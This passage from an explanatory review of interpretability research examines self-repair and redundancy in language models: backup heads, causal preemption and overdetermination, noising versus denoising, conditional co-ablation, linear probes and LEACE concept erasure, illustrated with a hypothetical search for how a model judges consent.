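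The law also doesn't cover the final rescaling. In these experiments, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response of the neurons checked, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported. The two figures don't conflict, because swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shorten the final vector, while deleting a component often does. Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling matters for deletions, so an ordinary ablation involves at least two mechanisms.

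### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Separate evidence suggests that parts of an undamaged model oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to +1 for vectors pointing the same way. If layers built on each other's work, the average should be zero or above. In five of the seven model families they studied, it was about −0.2 for neighbouring layers, mainly in the first two thirds of the model. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

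Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output up and down and measured how the next layer's output changed. The second layer opposed the first, and its opposition grew almost linearly with the first layer's output. When they removed the first layer's output, the second layer added something in the same direction as the missing output. This matches the dose law, though for whole layers. They warn that removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the reversal may have a separate cause.

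The second layer cancels some directions in the first layer's output almost completely and strengthens others by about half. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate meanings and the next, with more context, removes the unsuitable ones. If they are right, a layer that has just processed "agreed" might write that Maya consented, and the next layer might remove that because the sentence ends with "at gunpoint". Someone who looked for consent between those two layers would then find a signal that the second was about to remove.

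But this can't be the whole explanation of self-repair, because the opposition between neighbouring layers is absent from GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first found backup heads.

### What is left of the dormant backup

A dormant backup would be a part that does nothing in the intact model and starts working when another part fails. Ahmad and colleagues write that the backups reported in the name task are really the release of a coupling that was already active. But their law is more compatible with dormant backups than this claim suggests.

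A hypothetical head with its own contribution of 1.0 and a slope of −0.9 adds only 0.1 in the intact model, so a researcher who ablated it would call it unimportant. With the name movers at the midpoint, it adds 1.0. It therefore qualifies as a "backup component", since the term requires only that a part matter little until another part fails and a good deal afterwards. The head also lies exactly on the line, so it can act as a reserve even though the law rules out a sudden switch.

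A negative slope can also have two causes. Head 10.7 lowers the score of "Mary" when the name movers predict that name. A backup head has a negative slope because the name movers' output draws its attention away from "Mary", which stops it from helping. Five of the seven heads that follow the law are documented backups, and a sixth, 10.0, is one of the original name movers. As a group, the backups add to the margin even in the intact model. Most of them are better described as held back than as pushing the other way, so calling them counterweights is correct about their slope but misleading about what they do.

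The weights fit this reading. Ahmad and colleagues compared the name movers' output with the weights through which each of the ten heads reads the residual stream. Heads whose query weights, which help determine where they attend, matched the output more closely had steeper slopes. The value weights, which determine what the heads copy, showed no such relation. This suggests that the name movers mainly influence where later heads attend.

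Gong and colleagues supply the main evidence that the backups compensate for lost name movers. The backups' contribution grew as the researchers removed one, two and then all three name movers, while randomly chosen heads hardly changed. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did about as much damage, the same backups did not stand out. The backups kept about 80% of the growth in their importance when the researchers held the scale fixed, so rescaling wasn't the main cause. Freezing the eight heads that their method singled out, so that they could not respond to the loss of the name movers, lowered the model's margin by 0.90 points. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

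These tests show that the model depends on the response of those heads once the name movers are gone, but not that the heads were off before. Freezing a pure counterweight would also lower the margin, because it would keep subtracting as though the name movers were still there. The dose law would also lead us to expect a response that grows with each name mover removed.

A true switch is still possible. The two heads that barely responded to the swap, 10.1 and 10.6, are both documented backups. That experiment swapped the outputs of only two name movers and left the third free to respond, whereas Gong and colleagues zeroed all three. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 may react only when no name mover is left, which would make them candidates for a switch. Ahmad and colleagues concede that their results don't rule out a part that has almost no slope in the intact model but activates under ablation.

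The slope matters less for locating a concept than the other number in the law, which is a part's own contribution when the core carries no signal. A later part can then push toward the right verdict only if information about the statement reaches it by another route. A part whose own contribution is zero merely reverses the signal it gets from the core, so its "repair" is not evidence of a second source. Where Ahmad and colleagues could calculate it, the core accounted for a median of 39% of a direction's normal contribution. The rest came by other routes, although in many cases it made the direction push against the right answer. Information about truth therefore does travel by several routes in these models, but showing this requires a measurement of this kind, not just a score that held up.

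### Why training would produce any of this

Since self-repair doesn't depend on dropout, as McGrath and colleagues found, it may be a side effect of something useful in the intact model.

The most direct suggestion is that parts that oppose the answer keep the model from being too confident. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a model raises the probability of its top token from 98% to 99%. If that token is correct, the penalty falls by about 0.01. If another token is correct, and its probability has halved, the penalty rises by about 0.69. A part that lowers confident predictions can therefore reduce the average penalty even though it usually works against the right answer.

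McDougall and colleagues found some support for this. Most heads in GPT-2 small make its predictions more concentrated and more overconfident, while head 10.7 does the opposite. They also consider whether such heads form to stop the model from repeating earlier words where they don't fit, as in "love and love". The two explanations are compatible, and the researchers regard both as speculative. Under either explanation, the head is useful on ordinary text, and the repair appears only because an experimenter has removed what the head was suppressing.

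Models also seem to learn the opposition between neighbouring layers. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it appeared by 21% and then grew stronger. It is unclear what the model gains by writing something and cancelling it one layer later.

Backup heads need a different explanation, because they repeat a job that other heads already do. Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and each layer tends to reduce its error. On this view, an early component writes a signal that a name needs to be copied. Several later heads can do the copying, and the first one to act also writes a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the original signal stays in the stream and a later head responds to it, without any component having to detect the damage.

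*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a paper on models that make predictions from tables of data, cites self-repair as evidence for the hypothesis. That is weak support if the hypothesis is also meant to explain self-repair, so other experiments matter more. In one, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to its own input. Some heads then contributed less, and one in GPT-2 medium contributed even less as it received more of its own output, as expected if that output indicates that the work is done. Other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture. In a second experiment, they gave the backup heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backup heads began copying names, which suggests that both groups respond to the same signal.

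The hypothesis doesn't fit everything, since some heads seem to have no backup. Some tasks also take several steps in a fixed order, as when earlier heads detect that "John" occurs twice and later heads use the result. Rushing and Nanda suggest that such work may be too complex for many layers to repeat. A judgment about consent looks more like this kind of work than like copying a name, since the model has to establish who asked, what Maya understood and whether anyone threatened her. If Rushing and Nanda are right, several late heads might turn a finished judgment into a "Yes", but far fewer could work out the judgment again from the story.

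Research on damaged inputs offers a partial parallel. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only models only on error-free number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then corrupted some of the numbers and had the models predict the next one. With 40% of the positions corrupted, the models still got half the answers right. Removing some or even all of the heads in any one layer made little difference on average, so no single layer was responsible for the repair.

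Garg and Beck treat this as related to but distinct from self-repair after ablation, because the damage is in the text and not in the model. The result still shows that a model can learn to tolerate damage without being trained on it. Part of the reason may be that the sequences are redundant, since a few intact numbers are enough to infer the rule. Stories about consent are often redundant too. If Maya nods, signs a form and rolls up her sleeve, a model that misses one of these signs can still rely on the other two.

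## How can causes be found when one part can stand in for another?

Researchers who ablate one component at a time and keep only those whose loss changes the answer can miss components that matter, because others can stand in for them. Similarly, when Maya nods, signs a form and rolls up her sleeve, no single sign is needed to show that she consents, though each is evidence of it.

In an invented model, two attention heads, A and B, both carry the information that Maya consented. We remove a head by replacing its output with the one it gives for a version of the story where Maya only waits and it is unclear whether she consented. The table shows the margin of "Yes" over "No".

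| Heads removed | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | – |
| A | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 2.6 |

Removed alone, A costs the model a tenth of its margin and B a thirtieth. Removed together, they cost it 87%.

### The counterfactual test

Ablation studies rely on an idea of causation that the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973. An event E causally depends on an event C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) says that researchers who study the inside of models mostly take this theory for granted. When they ablate a head, they ask what would have happened without its output.

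The but-for test requires that E would not have happened without C. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, finds it hard to see how the test could be wrong when it does identify a cause. However, the test misses some causes.

Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. By the but-for test, neither rock was a cause, because the bottle would have broken without it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Suzy's rock plainly broke the bottle, but it fails the test too, because Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later. This is preemption, in which one cause acts and keeps another from acting.

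The numbers for A and B fit two explanations. Both heads may always write that Maya consented, with a later component that needs to receive it only once. Or A's output may keep B from writing it, much as the name movers in GPT-2 small seem to draw the backup heads' attention away from "Mary". We could test this by ablating A while freezing B at its normal output. If B was already writing the information, freezing it changes nothing and the margin stays at 2.7. If B writes it only when A is gone, the margin falls towards 0.4.

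Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined causation in ways that keep the counterfactual idea but allow more elaborate interventions. In Halpern's most recent version, which Dyrkolbotn discusses, we can change several things together while holding others at their actual values. The cause is the smallest set of things whose change prevents the outcome. If two rocks hit the bottle together, they are jointly the cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. The bottle then survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is the cause.

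Both methods have counterparts in research on models. Ablating A and B together is like taking away both rocks. Measuring A's direct effect while holding later components at their normal outputs is like keeping Billy's rock off the bottle.

Whether something counts as a cause can still depend on which alternatives we consider. In one of Dyrkolbotn's cases, Julie gives Bob a lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half a dose. By Halpern's definition, only Julie caused the death, since Bob would have lived without her dose. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane also counts as a cause, although she did the same thing in both versions. Ablation has a similar weakness, because its result depends on the replacement the researcher chooses.

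Lewis also counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences links them, but Mueller warns against assuming that E therefore depends on C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, head A may depend on an earlier head at the token "agreed", and the answer may depend on A, without the answer depending on the earlier head.

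Mueller expects dependence to carry along a chain mainly where the middle link is a bottleneck that all the information has to pass through. The whole residual stream at one layer is such a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret. Mueller sees no reason to expect one at the level of heads or neurons. Someone looking for a single head for consent is hoping for a bottleneck at that level.

### What single ablations miss

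Although two rocks seldom hit a bottle at the same moment, Mueller argues that overdetermination should be common in neural networks, because the many neurons in a layer act together and some of them push a later component the same way. If either of two neurons can raise a third almost to its maximum activation, then once one has done so, the other adds very little. An experimenter who ablates them one at a time sees two small effects and may discard both neurons.

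Single ablations therefore err consistently in one direction, by missing redundant parts, and nobody knows how many they miss. As indirect evidence that there are many redundant parts, Mueller points out that engineers can delete many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to imitate it, without losing much performance.

Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption and thinks they are easier to find than overdetermining causes, because one can ablate a known part and see which others begin to matter. Mueller also writes that simple ablation would find the original part and miss only the backup, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect. If the backup is perfect, removing the original doesn't change the output, and the experimenter misses both. Wang and colleagues found the name movers because they measured something close to direct effects.

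Mueller argues that models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If so, keeping the search manageable could mean missing whole kinds of information rather than a few random components. For example, if a model stores consent in more places than names, ablation studies will find fewer of the components that carry consent, even if those components matter more to the answer.

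Another objection is that a bottle either breaks or doesn't, while effects in a network come in degrees, and A and B do each have a small effect. But researchers usually set a threshold to decide which components belong to a circuit, and a threshold of half a point would exclude both heads. Even without a threshold, the individual effects of 0.3 and 0.1 are a poor guide to the heads' combined effect.

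The argument went further than the evidence available in 2024, when Mueller knew of preemption in large language models but of no demonstrated case in which several components simultaneously overdetermined an effect. Mueller also accepted that effects in a network often add up, so that each component's contribution can be detected.

### Measuring the interaction

The worked example gives a simple measure of how far A and B stand in for each other:

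interaction = joint loss − sum of the separate losses = 2.6 − (0.3 + 0.1) = 2.2

We get the same number by measuring how much more one head matters when the other is removed. Removing B causes a drop of 0.1 points with A in place and 2.3 points with A gone, a difference of 2.2. The drop from removing A grows from 0.3 to 2.5 points when B is gone, again a difference of 2.2. If the heads worked independently, the interaction would be zero.

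The losses that Gong and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small give an interaction of 0.72 points between the name movers and the backup heads. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, reports a similar pattern on a sorting task. Removing one component from a group lowered accuracy by 3.1% on average, while removing the whole group lowered it by 43.8%. Ye describes this as 14 times what the individual results predict, but 14 is the ratio to the average loss from removing a single component. The fair comparison is with the sum of the individual losses, which would give a smaller ratio.

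A counterweight also produces a positive interaction, so a positive interaction doesn't prove that there is a second copy. In the earlier case, a head adds 2 points to the score for "Yes" and a neuron subtracts 1.4. Removing the head lowers the score by 0.6, whether or not the neuron is removed too, while removing only the neuron raises it by 1.4. The interaction is 0.6 − (0.6 − 1.4) = 1.4, although only the head has any information about Maya. The neuron can be told apart from a backup because removing it makes no difference once the head is gone, which is when removing a backup would matter most.

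The bigger problem is finding the right components to remove together. An experimenter could test all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. But if a third head also carried consent, removing any two would have no visible effect. The name movers and their backups number eleven, and there are more than nine quadrillion ways to choose eleven heads from the model's 144.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Patching in both directions takes less computation. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain why it helps in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, which distinguishes three ways several components can feed into a later one. In an AND gate, the later component needs all of its inputs, as when two half doses of poison are lethal only together. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, as when either of two full doses would be lethal alone. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own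 share.

Chen and colleagues built a tiny transformer with two heads to illustrate the three gates. This is its output with different heads left in place, and the interaction that follows from it:

| Heads in place | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Most searches for circuits begin with the procedure at the top of this table, noising, which patches corrupted values into a normal run one part at a time. Noising finds both heads of the AND gate, because corrupting either one changes the output from 1 to 0. It misses both heads of the OR gate, because the output stays at 1 when only one of them is corrupted.

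Denoising starts with a corrupted run and patches in normal values. Restoring either head of the OR gate changes the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both heads. Restoring one head of the AND gate does not change the output while the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds neither. Noising and denoising both find the ADDER gate.

A and B behave almost like an OR gate. If they carry everything that differs between the two stories, the margin on the corrupted prompt is 0.4. Restoring A raises it by 2.5 to 2.9, and restoring B raises it by 2.3 to 2.7. Each head looks almost sufficient for the answer under denoising but nearly irrelevant under noising.

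A judgment about consent probably involves AND gates as well. One component might detect that Maya agreed, another that nobody threatened her, and a later component might need both signals. If the corrupted story lacks both facts, restoring either component alone won't produce a "Yes", so a researcher who relied on denoising would miss both components.

Some search methods remove components one at a time and never put them back, so their result depends on the order. Suppose the method removes any head whose removal lowers the score by less than half a point. If it tests A first, it removes A, which lowers the score by 0.3, and then has to keep B, because removing B would now lower the score by 2.3. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Two researchers could therefore report different locations for consent, each with a circuit that reproduces the model's answers. The same can happen with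 explanations of a whole model.

Chen and colleagues recommend running both procedures and comparing the results. They assign connections that only noising finds to AND gates, connections that only denoising finds to OR gates, and connections that both find to ADDER gates. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups, while AND gates usually combined heads with different functions.

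We can't infer from this how common redundancy is, because the proportions of the three gates depended heavily on the search method. The labels also depend on the two searches keeping about the same number of connections. If one search keeps many more, ADDER connections get mislabeled as AND or OR.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, worked out how the two procedures are related. They call the gain from denoising a component its pure effect, and show that

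noising effect = pure effect + interaction with the rest of the model

For head A, the pure effect of 2.5 and the interaction of −2.2 add up to a noising effect of 0.3. The interaction is negative because it measures how much the rest of the model reduces what A seems to contribute. The real numbers for head 9.9, one of the name movers in GPT-2 small, are similar. Its pure effect is 2.575 and its interaction is −2.281, so its noising effect is only 0.294. It ranks first among the 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising.

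The heads that help detect the second "John" show the opposite pattern. All nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising, but only one does under denoising. Their pure effects are close to zero, because restoring one head in a corrupted run does little without the others.

How much the two rankings differ depends on the prompts. Their correlation was 0.92 when the corrupted sentence only swapped Mary and John, but fell to 0.51 when it used three unrelated names, and to 0.15 with such names in GPT-2 medium. Similar prompts produce similar internal values, so replacing one value with the other can produce only a small interaction. A researcher who changes only one word in the story about Maya may therefore see the two methods agree and overlook the redundancy.

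Finding out what backs up the name movers requires ablating them, because even a strong interaction with the rest of the model doesn't identify a component's partner. Three of the backup heads that behave most like name movers have negative interactions, as redundant parts should, but their effects hardly changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. The effect of head 10.2, whose interaction with the rest of the model is small, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 points.

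### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned this into a method, which they call conditional co-ablation. The researcher first names a primary set, such as the three name movers. Then they ablate every other component twice, once with the primary set in place and once with it removed:

score = size of the effect without the primary set − size of the effect with it

Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect using the changes in all tokens' logits, not just those of the right and wrong names. They take the variance of these changes, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gave it. They therefore don't need to know the right answer. The method takes about two tests per candidate, or 283 for the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small.

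If we use points of margin instead and make A the primary set, B scores 2.3 − 0.1 = 2.2. A head scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions or never matters. The neuron that subtracts 1.4 points in response to a head gets a negative score when that head is the primary set, because the neuron's effect disappears, so it isn't counted as a backup.

Gong and colleagues also prove that studying components one at a time in the intact model may not be enough. Their proof uses a small artificial model, which we can write as

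score for "Yes" = rest + w × [q + (1 − q) × b]

Here q is 1 when the primary set is in place and 0 when it is gone, b is the activation of a backup, and w is the amount that either the primary set or the backup can add to the score. Another component has an activation, n, equal to b, but isn't connected to the answer. In the intact model, b and n are both 1.

While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup or nudging its activation changes nothing. The same is true of n. The two components have the same activation, the same gradient (the response to a nudge) and the same ablation effect, so any score calculated from these must be the same for both. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, and ablating the backup lowers the output by w, while ablating n still has no effect.

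The proof covers only those three measurements, and an intact model may contain other clues. In GPT-2 small, the documented backups attend to the right name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do on average, and this alone is enough to identify most of them. But using this clue requires knowing beforehand that a backup name mover should attend to the name, and there is no equally obvious thing for a consent head to attend to.

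Gong and colleagues also show what the change in a component's effect consists of. If the primary set contains A₁ and A₂, then

effect of B without A₁ and A₂ = effect of B alone + interaction with A₁ + interaction with A₂ + three-way interaction

Suppose each of the three heads carries consent perfectly, so that the margin stays at 3.0 until the last one is removed and then drops to 0.4. Removing B alone has no effect, and neither does removing any pair, so the first three terms are zero and the three-way interaction is 2.6. A search through all pairs would miss it. Removing A₁ and A₂ together and then removing B shows the full 2.6, but this test doesn't show how a total divides among the terms when several of them are nonzero.

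To test the method, Gong and colleagues checked whether it could find the eight documented backup heads. They report the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard score computed on the intact model. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so comparing those effects with effects in the intact model matters a good deal. Still, only four of the top eight heads ranked by conditional co-ablation are documented backups.

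The result also depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall change in the output. With these as the primary set, the method scored about 0.40, worse than guessing.

This test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five likely backups, chosen for their attention, their ability to copy names and their weak contribution in the intact model. Three of the five were on the original list. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on the new list, and single ablation scored 0.444.

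Gong and colleagues also tested eight models from six other families, but this evidence is weaker because nobody has a list of those models' backup heads to check against. In each model, they removed the four strongest heads that continue repeated sequences, together with ten more chosen by their method, and measured how much worse the model became at continuing such sequences. In all eight, the damage was 1.9 to 22 times as great as with ten random heads. But removing heads that already mattered in the intact model would also increase the damage, even if they weren't backups. Choosing heads by a gradient-based ranking from the intact model did about as well, with an average factor of 6.9, compared with 6.7 for their method.

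The main limit of conditional co-ablation is that the researcher must already know the primary set. For the name task, Gong and colleagues could take the name movers from earlier work, and even one of the three was enough to find most of the backups. For consent, a researcher would have to find the first head another way. Single ablation would work poorly because it makes both A and B look dispensable. Denoising would be better, as long as the head isn't in an AND gate with another head that is still corrupted.

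## Is the same concept stored in several places?

Conditional co-ablation needs a first component to start from, and a natural way to find one is to check which heads' outputs reveal whether somebody consented. Researchers do this with a linear probe, a simple formula that they fit to a model's internal vectors. They would run the model on many stories, save a head's output for each, label the stories by whether the person consented, and look for the weights w and the constant b that make

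prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

match the labels as closely as possible. Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the head's output. If the formula also works on new stories, the output contains information that goes along with consent.

Probes often succeed at many places in the same model, but their success can't prove that the model stores many copies of the concept.

### Readable, used and sufficient

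Information is readable at a place in a model if a probe can recover it there. The model uses the information at that place if changing it there changes the model's behavior. The information there is sufficient if the model can still do the task when every other source of it is removed. A model has redundant copies of a concept only if at least two places are each sufficient.

A successful probe shows that some information can be read from the model, but that information may not be the concept. If most of the stories about consent contain the word "agreed", a probe can succeed by recognising that word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and check whether the probe can learn those labels too. If it can, it may have succeeded on the real concept by memorisation. Even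 a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to remove or change the information and see whether the model behaves differently.

A clear demonstration comes from AION-1, a transformer with about 300 million parameters that processes brightness measurements and images of galaxies rather than language. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used it to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance. They also trained probes for spatial extent, which is how spread out a galaxy looks. They scored both with R², the share of the variation between galaxies that a prediction accounts for.

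In the first of the model's 12 layers, Head 1 had the best probe score for spatial extent, 0.767. Yet zeroing that head lowered the R² of the redshift predictions by less than 0.001, from 0.931. Replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness lowered R² to 0.556, so the model does use spatial extent. But it doesn't need Head 1 for this, and a probe on the other eleven heads together still scored 0.771.

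Head 3 had the lowest probe score for spatial extent, but zeroing it lowered R² by 0.052, while zeroing any other head in the layer lowered it by at most 0.003. Using probe scores to decide which head mattered would therefore have meant picking the wrong one. With the other eleven heads fixed at their average outputs, so that only Head 3's output varied with the galaxy, R² was still 0.928. This suggests that Head 3 is close to sufficient for the task among the heads of its layer, although Zhang and colleagues could not work out what it computes.

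A language model can also lose ability while a concept stays readable. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), researchers zeroed the 130 heads most closely associated with repeated patterns. The model got worse at its task, but the concept representation measured in later heads was as good as before. Removing random heads damaged it more. So even if a probe for consent still works after an ablation, the model may have lost something it needs to answer the question.

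### Copies or a distributed code

If removing any one component makes no difference but removing a whole group does a lot of damage, the group may contain copies, each of which could do the job alone. Or it may hold a distributed code, in which many components contribute a little and none could do the job alone. Removing components one at a time gives the same result in both cases.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) found a way to separate them. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter language model whose MLP units are easier to interpret than ordinary neurons. Many are intersection units, which multiply two numbers between 0 and 1, so the result is high only if both are high. For example, such a unit could respond when somebody agrees and nobody has made a threat.

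Removing a single intersection unit typically changed the model's loss by almost nothing, while removing all of them, across every layer, raised it by 0.65 nats, equivalent to nearly halving the probability of the correct next token. This contrast alone is weak evidence of redundancy, because a unit that responds to something rare will hardly affect the average loss even if no other unit does the same thing.

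The better evidence comes from the rank of the units' combined output, meaning the number of fixed directions needed to rebuild it. Imagine 720 units that are copies of four detectors, 180 of each. Copies become active together, so their combined output at any token t is

output(t) = a₁(t)W₁ + a₂(t)W₂ + a₃(t)W₃ + a₄(t)W₄

where a₁(t) is the activity of one detector and W₁ is the sum of the vectors that its 180 copies write. Four directions are enough to rebuild the output of all 720 units, so the rank is 4. If the units all responded to different things, four directions would recover only a small part of it.

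Oskin removed all the intersection units in one layer, added back an approximation of their output built from r directions, and increased r to see when the model recovered. At layer 0, four directions undid 95% of the damage. The layer computes only a handful of different things, with about 180 duplicate units for each, and each thing was matched by the activity of a single unit with a correlation above 0.9. At layers 9 and 10, near the top of the 12-layer model, recovery took about 256 directions.

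A high rank doesn't prove that a code is distributed, because 256 unrelated single-unit detectors would also need 256 directions. Oskin therefore checked whether single units could replace the patterns that mattered in the late layers, and found none that could. The best correlations between a unit and a pattern were between 0.4 and 0.7, and each pattern combined the activity of 15 to 40 units.

The most prominent pattern in a layer was also not the most useful. In every layer, one pattern accounted for 74% to 90% of the variation in the units' output, but at layer 10, restoring that pattern alone undid only 3.7% of the damage. Someone looking for consent among the strongest signals in a late layer could miss the ones that affect the answer.

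The model seems to spread a feature over several units when the feature is more abstract. At layer 10, a single unit detected line breaks perfectly, and single units did nearly as well as the whole layer at detecting digits, punctuation and capitalised words. But a pattern that responds to the boundaries between clauses and sentences was spread over 21 units, and no single unit reproduced it. Consent seems more like a clause boundary than a line break, since no particular token marks it. Still, consent and clause boundaries are very different, and Oskin tested no value words. The results also come from a single training run of a small model that Oskin built and trained to have sharply responding units, though Oskin thinks ordinary transformers plausibly have the same structure.

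### Erasing a concept and finding it again

Researchers can also remove a concept from the residual stream itself, whichever components wrote it there. Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, deletes everything that a linear probe could use. For a concept that we can express as a number, such as 1 for consent and 0 for refusal, it replaces each vector x with

r(x) = x − σ × [σᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ]

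Here μ is the average vector, Σ describes how the coordinates of x vary with each other, and σ lists how each coordinate varies with the concept. Apart from a constant, the expression in the first bracket is the best linear guess of the concept from x. LEACE subtracts the direction σ in proportion to that guess. The covariance that remains between the vector and the concept is

σ − σ × (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ) = 0

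Once no coordinate varies with the concept, no linear probe can do better than guess the average every time.

Zhang and colleagues used LEACE to erase spatial extent from the output of the astronomy model's first layer. They then let the rest of the model run and trained new probes at each later stage. These are the R² scores with and without the erasure:

| Stage | Spatial extent, normal | Spatial extent, after erasure | Redshift, normal | Redshift, after erasure |
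|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first layer | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 |
| After the next attention step | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 |
| End of the model | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 |

After a single attention step, spatial extent was almost as readable as if nothing had been erased. Redshift also seemed to recover at that point, but by the end of the model its readability was about 0.05 lower than it would have been without the erasure. When the researchers instead erased a direction found using shuffled labels, the drop was only 0.01. The information that came back therefore did not fully replace what they had erased.

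One likely reason for the return is that Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser, LEACE, to the mean of each galaxy's 585 token vectors, most of which represent patches of the image. LEACE's guarantee therefore covers only the mean. Suppose that after the erasure, one token has the value +1 and another −1 for a spread-out galaxy, and the signs are reversed for a compact one. The average is 0 for both galaxies, so a probe on the average can't distinguish them. An attention head that attends mostly to one of the two tokens can still produce different outputs for the two galaxies.

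LEACE also leaves in place any information that a linear formula can't extract, and later layers, which are nonlinear, can turn it into a form that a probe can read. Or the model may work out spatial extent again from the image patches. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the model recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one.

None of these explanations requires a second finished copy of the concept, only that the evidence for it is still available. If damage at layer 10 erased a language model's judgment about Maya, layer 11 might recompute it from the word "agreed". Such a model would be hard to disrupt, but a researcher looking for a second copy of the judgment would find one only after the first was erased.

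Nobody has shown the same quick return for a value word in a language model, and the erasure experiments on language models address narrower questions. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied LEACE to BERT, an early language model from Google. Erasing negation at layer 6 cut accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another from 59% to 45.7%, so the model was using the erased direction. But erasing negation at deeper layers slightly improved the result on average, so the same concept can evidently help with a task at one depth and interfere with it at another.

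*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) compares LEACE with a gentler edit that shrinks some directions without deleting them. Across three language models, new probes scored 0.893 both before and after the gentler edit, because a probe can make up for a smaller signal with larger weights. A probe trained before the edit might have failed, which would have wrongly suggested that the concept was gone. LEACE did lower the scores of new probes, but the researchers did not have the models write anything afterwards, so the effect on behaviour is unknown.

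### Different neurons, same change of answer

To show that a place is sufficient, researchers have to intervene on it and nothing else. Yavuz did this exhaustively for small groups of neurons, in response to a demonstration in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that most neurons in a network are understandable without first using a tool to untangle them.

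*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an experiment in which Goodfire gave the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*. The model correctly answered "Scar". After Goodfire removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The group matters, but Yavuz wanted to know how much of it was necessary and whether other neurons could have had the same effect.

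Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Each group has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. The questions had two steps. For example, to say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz replaced the neurons' values at the last token with their values on a question about the first step alone, whose answer is "Simba". He then checked whether the model now preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

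| Model | Questions whose answer flips with all 12 neurons | Of these, questions that non-overlapping subsets also flip | Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never flipped an answer. The full group flipped the answers to 28 questions, and for 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone.

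These subsets need not be copies, though. Suppose that four neurons each move the margin between "Scar" and "Simba" by 1.2 points. If "Scar" leads by 2 points, any two of the neurons can flip the answer, so there are two non-overlapping pairs that each suffice. If "Scar" leads by 4 points, flipping the answer takes all four. The neurons are the same in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

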